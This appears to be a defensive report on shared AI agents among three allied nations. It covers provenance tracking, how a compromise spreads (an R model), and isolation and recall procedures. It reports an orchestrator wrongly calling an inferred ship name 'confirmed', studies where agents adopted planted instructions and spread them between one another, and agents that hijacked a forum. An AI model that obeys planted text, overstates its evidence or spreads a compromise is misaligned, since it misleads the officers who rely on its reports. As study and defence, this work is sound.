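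| Agent | What it reported | What the basis field should have contained |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent | Survey ship in Sector 6 | Ship: observed. Type: inferred from a crane, 60% |
| B's agent | Survey ship *Marlin* | Position: observed by radar. Name: inferred from A's type and the traffic list, 48% |
| C's orchestrator | *Marlin* confirmed by drone and radar | Name: inferred. No agent has read a name or IMO number |

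An ordinary program could then enforce two rules. An agent may not change a claim from inferred to observed without new evidence, and it may call a name "confirmed" only if someone has read the name or number on the ship. The program would have rejected the orchestrator's sentence.

The field doesn't help if A's agent marks its guess as an observation. Requiring the agent to list the visible features reduces this risk, because an officer who reads "crane at stern" can see that many ships would fit that description. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) finds that probabilities alone can leave out information the receiving agent needs, but also that models sometimes fail to use all the evidence they get. The program should therefore apply the rules itself instead of relying on the orchestrator to do so.

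Recording where claims come from can also limit the spread of false ones. Xie and colleagues added software that tracked each claim's history and intervened when necessary. The software kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### Checking every hand-off or only the important ones

Suppose the agents produce 100 reports an hour, each after six hand-offs. An officer who spent 30 seconds checking each hand-off would need five hours to check one hour's reports. If only ten of the reports could lead to action, the officer could check just those, spend three minutes on each, which is enough time to open the original photograph, and finish in half an hour.

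Checking only the final report need not be less reliable. With six steps at 95%, one check at the end that catches and corrects 80% of the faulty reports gives almost the same result as a check at every step:

0.74 + 0.26 × 0.80 ≈ 0.95

But errors are often harder to see at the end of the chain. An officer who reads that drone and radar have confirmed the *Marlin* has little reason to doubt the report. If the final check catches only 40% of the faulty reports, the chain succeeds about 84% of the time. The basis field makes a late check more effective because it shows the officer which claims began as guesses.

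The nearest experimental evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who gave retrieved documents either to every agent or to one agent that REPA had selected. Helping one agent took 55% to 60% as much text processing as helping all of them. Accuracy was two percentage points lower with one model and four points higher with another, but it fell by more than two points with a third. The results suggest that selective help can work if it goes to the right agent, though the experiment tested extra documents rather than checks by officers.

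For the strait, a program should check the basis field at every hand-off, since this uses almost no resources. Officers should compare a claim with its original evidence before they act on it or decide not to act because of it. They should also check a small random sample of routine reports, because nobody can always tell which ones will matter. The *Marlin*'s name may be a routine entry at 05:52 but become the reason for keeping a patrol boat in port at 09:00. If an officer finds the mistake then, someone also has to correct every report that has used the name since 05:52.

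## How a compromise spreads, and how to contain it

An agent is compromised when somebody outside its delegation chain can steer what it does. An enemy who compromised one of the three agents could deliberately cause the same false report that mist and a bad guess produced, and so keep the patrol boat in port. A compromised agent may still send mostly correct reports, because an intruder gains more from an agent that its partners trust.

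### Routes between allied systems

Planted instructions are commands hidden in material an agent reads, such as a port notice that Nation A's agent forwards without detecting the command. A language model receives its orders and its working material as one stream of text, so it can confuse the two. If the agent saves a planted instruction or a false fact to memory, it may affect an unrelated task days later, even after someone has deleted the original notice.

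An intruder with stolen credentials can send requests in an agent's name without touching its model. An attacker who tampers with a model or update doesn't have to deceive the agent, because the owner's staff install the tampered version themselves. Agents that never exchange messages can still be compromised together if they share a supplier. The three nations could keep their networks completely separate and still load the same tampered component on the same night.

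In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for several days and failed to break in, then its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached salary data, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of systems but said that its source code and model weights were untouched. It also said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

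The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Inc. Russia, relaying the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of hiding part of its activity, against the programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a commercial reason for its version. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, studied the findings and called them serious. Neither company disputes that the direct attempts failed and the route through a supplier worked, which is what matters most for allies.

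The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October used several routes into the company. In June an engineer installed a tampered copy of a software tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they infected another employee's computer through a fake job interview. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the theft.

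How much AI contributed is disputed. The day after the theft, experts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that AI was involved, but Binance had not yet published its report. The security executive Ori Segal later argued that the hijacked AI tool was new but the other steps needed no language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars) notes that Binance's report left out what the tool was and how the attackers used it. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. Nothing published about either case describes one agent compromising another, so the two cases offer evidence about how attackers get in but not about how a compromise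 spreads between agents.

### Why an ally's agent is a valuable entry point

An intruder can attack whichever of the three nations has the weakest defences. If each has a 5% chance of being breached in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. C can improve its own defences but has little influence over B's.

An intruder who controls B's agent also gains the trust that others place in B. The agent's credentials are genuine, and C's staff expect to hear from it. Language models have also tended to trust other agents. In the tests reported in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model carried out a harmful request when it came from another agent, although newer models may be more careful. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an indirect version, in which an intruder uses a barely trusted agent to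 influence a fully trusted one. C's officers might ignore a claim from a harbour authority's chatbot, but they would read it in a report from A's agent.

A compromise can spread even through a system that scores well on security. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) describes a warehouse patrol by robots that ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model. The system scored 100 for security, but the measure of spread from one compromised robot reached 0.69.

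### The spread condition

Whether a compromise grows or dies out depends on how many further agents each compromised agent compromises on average. Epidemiologists use the same number for diseases and call it R. In its simplest form:

R = c × p

Here c is the number of other agents that a compromised agent reaches before someone detects it, and p is the chance that each of them accepts what it sends. If it reaches six and each accepts with probability 0.25, R is 1.5 and the compromise can grow. Growth is not certain, because about a third of such outbreaks would still die out by chance. If the allies limit each agent to three contacts, R falls to 0.75 and the expected total, including the first agent, is:

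1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

The total of four is an average. In 42% of cases (0.75³) the first agent would compromise no other agent, and in some of the remaining cases the total would be well above four.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits R into five factors: how often agents make contact, how long a compromised agent stays active, and the chances that a message arrives, that it works and that its effect lasts. This helps in comparing defences. For example, a compromised agent that contacts a new partner every ten minutes and stays active for an hour reaches six partners. Detecting it after half an hour would reduce R as much as halving its rate of contact.

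The model assumes that clean agents never run short, so every contact is with a new one, and that each agent accepts independently with the same probability. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that real systems break such assumptions through shared infrastructure, related credentials, limited numbers and defenders who react. In the strait, B's agent has only two partners, so it would compromise 0.5 more agents on average, however long it stayed active. But there is a 44% chance that it would compromise at least one of its partners, which include C's orchestrator. The condition is more informative for a network of dozens of agents across an alliance.

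An average can also hide a vulnerable group. Suppose half an alliance's agents run on model X and half on model Y, and compromises rarely cross between them. If each compromised X agent compromises 1.2 others and each Y agent 0.3, the average is 0.75, but the compromise can still grow among the X agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses a separate rate for each pair of model families. The formula doesn't cover a tampered update from a common supplier, which can compromise every customer at once even if no agent passes anything on.

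Cleaning agents one at a time may achieve little while the rest stay connected. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a network in which each agent has five active links and 5% of agents are cleaned in every cycle, after which they can be compromised again. With the success rates measured in the paper's experiments, the share of compromised agents in the model settles at 95–97%.

### Experiments with language-model agents

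The largest recent experiment suggests that R can exceed one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workplaces and households with 3 to 12 AI assistants each. The assistants had private memories and no direct links, but their users exchanged files. The researchers planted instructions in one file and counted how many assistants adopted the goal in it. The share ranged from 38% with GPT-5.6 Luna to 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

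In larger runs, with 30 assistants and three planted files, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants with Luna and at least 90% with the two most susceptible models. Assistants compromised early in a run each spread the attack to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Of all the compromised assistants, 53% passed it to nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept compromising new readers for 41 of the run's roughly 60 time steps. Resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next affected file the assistant reads can compromise it again.

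In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion, calling the risk "real but currently limited". They gave one agent in a six-agent programming team an idea to spread by message. An idea about the supremacy of AI took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could contact only one teammate, the idea seldom reached the rest. In a second test, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, so an idea survived only in the files they kept. Several harmful instructions passed through many meetings this way, but the same approach largely failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message.

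Allied agents in the strait read each other's reports as part of their work, as the assistants did with shared files, and have more reason to trust them than posts by strangers. But every assistant in a *Share-Borne AI Virus* run used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to it. Tuning it took 4,002 trial runs for Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. Their main attack also needed assistants that could send files to an outside service, which a military network can forbid. Three different models behind strict controls on outgoing data should be considerably harder to compromise in succession, though nobody has published a test of that arrangement with military agents.

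### Limits to set before the operation

The first defence is to keep instructions separate from data. C's orchestrator should treat everything in B's reports as information about ships, and accept orders only through the signed grants that carry B's authority. Microsoft's FIDES enforces this kind of separation, but agents complete somewhat fewer tasks under it. A written warning takes almost no effort to add. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas made agents nearly immune, even when the researchers developed new attacks against it. Some warned agents also persuaded a compromised one to delete its instructions. A state could make far more attempts than a research team, so C should use the warning in addition to technical controls.

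A filter can check what an agent is about to save in its memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested one that caught every entry from the main attack but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless entries that resembled instructions. In the strait, such a filter might block a legitimate note such as "treat Sector 6 as closed until noon". Holding flagged notes for an officer to review would avoid losing them but would delay them.

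The next defence is to limit what each link can do. B's agent needs to send positions and request searches, but not to install software on C's computers or edit the standing instructions that C's orchestrator loads at every start. Those instructions need particular protection because, in the paired meetings, agents that had stored a harmful message there passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it in other files. The drawback of locking the instructions is that an officer has to make every alteration when circumstances change.

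An alliance could reduce contact between agents by dividing them into small groups and letting only reports in a fixed format pass between groups. Removing free text from messages means they carry fewer planted instructions, but it also removes any doubts and reasons. Because a few widely read agents did most of the spreading in the experiment, the strictest controls should go on C's orchestrator, whose reports everyone reads. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for the loss of efficiency that such controls cause. Allies should measure this loss in an exercise before they choose the controls, because staff may work around a safe system if they find it too slow.

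### Detecting, isolating and revoking

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that complex military AI will make foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure. C therefore needs a first response that is right for both.

Disconnecting an agent automatically at every alarm is a poor rule. Suppose B's agent sends 300 reports an hour and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, which produces a false alarm about every three hours and twenty minutes. If each alarm disconnects B for half an hour, C loses B's agent about 13% of the time, even without an attack. An enemy who knew the rule could also provoke alarms deliberately. But waiting for proof is risky too. The attackers at Binance had nine days between hijacking the AI tool and stealing the money.

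C can isolate an agent in stages. It can first stop the agent's reports from entering the common picture automatically, while officers continue to read them. It can then refuse the agent's requests, and finally close the connection. The first step takes some of the officers' time and is justified even on weak evidence. Closing the connection could leave part of the strait unwatched unless B's radar tracks still arrive over a separate direct link, which B also needs in case it loses its model. The Atlantic Council report recommends more generally that NATO keep secondary systems for passing information and rehearse using them.

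Revoking B's credentials blocks an intruder's new requests but does not stop tasks already under way. After Binance suspended withdrawals, money continued to leave because the system had already authorised those transfers, according to Engadget's *Binance attackers used fake job interviews*. C must therefore also cancel B's unfinished tasks, including those its agent has passed to others. B should issue new credentials from a separate machine, even if this keeps its agent offline for longer, because the intruder may also obtain any issued through the compromised computer.

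### Recalling false information and letting the agent return

Removing the intruder leaves the false reports in place, along with every conclusion that other agents drew from them. Someone has to trace those conclusions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that this requires a record of which evidence, memories and messages each claim and action depended on. In the strait, the random number attached to every original observation can be used for this tracing. C can send A the numbers of the withdrawn observations, and A's system can find which of its own reports relied on them.

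*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises quarantining suspect material and recording what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion destroys the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident. It also points out that a repair covers only the derived material that somebody has found. A recall will therefore miss a summary that has lost its observation numbers.

Searching by origin works much better than searching for suspicious content. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven ways to clean an agent's memory after 30 false or harmful entries had been planted in it. Methods scored higher for removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from coming back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. Plausible false facts contain nothing for such software to recognise.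 However, the best method is difficult for allies to use, because B's agent was a trusted source until C began to suspect it, and most of its reports are probably true.

Few researchers have studied recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 with any way to return to an earlier state and none that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. It found almost nothing on systems with several agents. An alliance would have to rehearse recalls itself to learn how long they take.

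Returning an agent to an earlier saved state is quick but can reintroduce the problem. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how a system may restore files from before a clean-up together with a record from after it, so the agent treats the bad files as already checked. B should therefore restore files, memory and records from the same moment, then scan them again. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) finds that defences which spread one common cure to all agents make them retrieve the same material repeatedly and leave the source of the infection in place. This is another reason for each nation to clean its own agent.

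Anthropic reconnected the affected services only after its suppliers confirmed they had closed the gaps. Binance reopened withdrawals in groups after security checks, as Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports. B's agent could likewise return in stages. Officers would first read its reports, then let it feed the common picture, and only later restore its right to request drone searches. Each stage leaves C short of help for longer. If B is the only nation with radar coverage of a minefield, C might reasonably accept reports from B's agent earlier and check each one against the direct radar link.

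### Whether to warn partners

B will probably notice some compromises before its partners do, but it has reasons not to warn them immediately. A warning would reveal that B's defences have failed, and A might respond by sharing less. An enemy with a source in A's headquarters could also learn of the failure. If B investigates for six hours before warning anyone, and its compromised agent sends 60 reports an hour, its partners will receive another 360 reports that they have no reason to doubt.

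B can ease the dilemma by issuing the warning separately from the explanation. Two days after the Binance theft, the FBI published 628 addresses linked to the stolen assets and urged companies to block transactions with them. They could do this without knowing how the attackers had got in, which Binance described only three days later. Cathedral told the makers of the vulnerable software about the flaws without naming them in public. B could likewise tell its partners to disregard its agent's reports since 04:00, then explain the cause later or only to a small group of cleared officers.

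People also delay warnings because they fear blame. Segal notes that an employee whose work computer was infected during a fake job interview must admit to job hunting on it to report the infection, and advises companies to promise in advance not to punish such reports. The three governments could promise each other that, once a nation's agent has passed the agreed tests, they will not deny that nation access because it gave a prompt warning.

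Some channels for ordinary cyber incidents already exist. Organisations exchange technical signs of attacks on MISP, an open-source platform that began in the Belgian armed forces and NATO helped to develop. NATO's and the EU's cyber-incident teams have had an information-sharing arrangement since 2016. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires many essential organisations to send national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, though it exempts public bodies that work in defence. These arrangements suit stolen credentials and malicious software better than an agent that has absorbed a false belief, because the belief may leave no file for partners to search for.

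Rules for reporting AI incidents are less settled. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that its agents had hijacked the forum, and said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but its entries can be as general as *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an AI-written summary of a company's fraud figures. Officers in the strait need a message within minutes that identifies the agent, when to start distrusting it and which observations to withdraw. The three nations should agree on that message, and on who must send it, before they connect their agents.

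### C suspects B's agent

At 07:10 B's agent sends a report about a ferry, including a sentence that would make C's orchestrator give B's reports priority from now on. C's checking program blocks the report and alerts the duty officer. The sentence could be a planted instruction or a clumsy phrase from a faulty model. B's staff last compared the agent with its saved reference copy at 04:00 and found no difference.

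The officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is compromised, so cutting a link is worthwhile if a compromised agent would do more than five times as much harm through it as losing the link would. This justifies suspending the agent's right to request searches, because a misdirected drone could leave the minefield unwatched and officers can still request searches by radio. It also justifies keeping B's written reports away from the orchestrator, but not giving up B's radar tracks, which reach C over a direct link that bypasses the agent.

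By 07:13 the officer has made both cuts, asked A to hold a drone flying to a sector chosen by B's agent, and telephoned B's duty officer on a line that no agent uses. C's orchestrator may also be compromised, because it has read B's reports all morning. The officer's staff copy its memory for investigators and start a clean version that works only from A's reports and the direct radar link.

Since 04:00, B's agent has sent 90 reports, and C has issued 35 that used them. At 30 seconds each, reading all 125 would take more than an hour. A program therefore marks them all as suspect at once and sends A the list of observation numbers. The staff then sort them by type:

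| Earlier output | What C does with it |
|---|---|
| Ship positions from B's agent | Restores those that match the direct radar link |
| Names and types from B's agent | Withdraws them until someone reads the name or number on the ship |
| C's summaries that used those names | Withdraws them and issues new ones |
| A's photographs from searches that B's agent requested | Keeps them, but checks which areas the drone missed as a result |

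Four of the suspect reports support actions already under way, including a patrol boat's course. The officer radios the boat's crew, then checks these four before the others, taking three minutes for each. If B later discovers that the intruder arrived the previous evening, C will have to repeat the recall from that earlier time. It can do this only if its staff have quarantined the old reports instead of deleting them.
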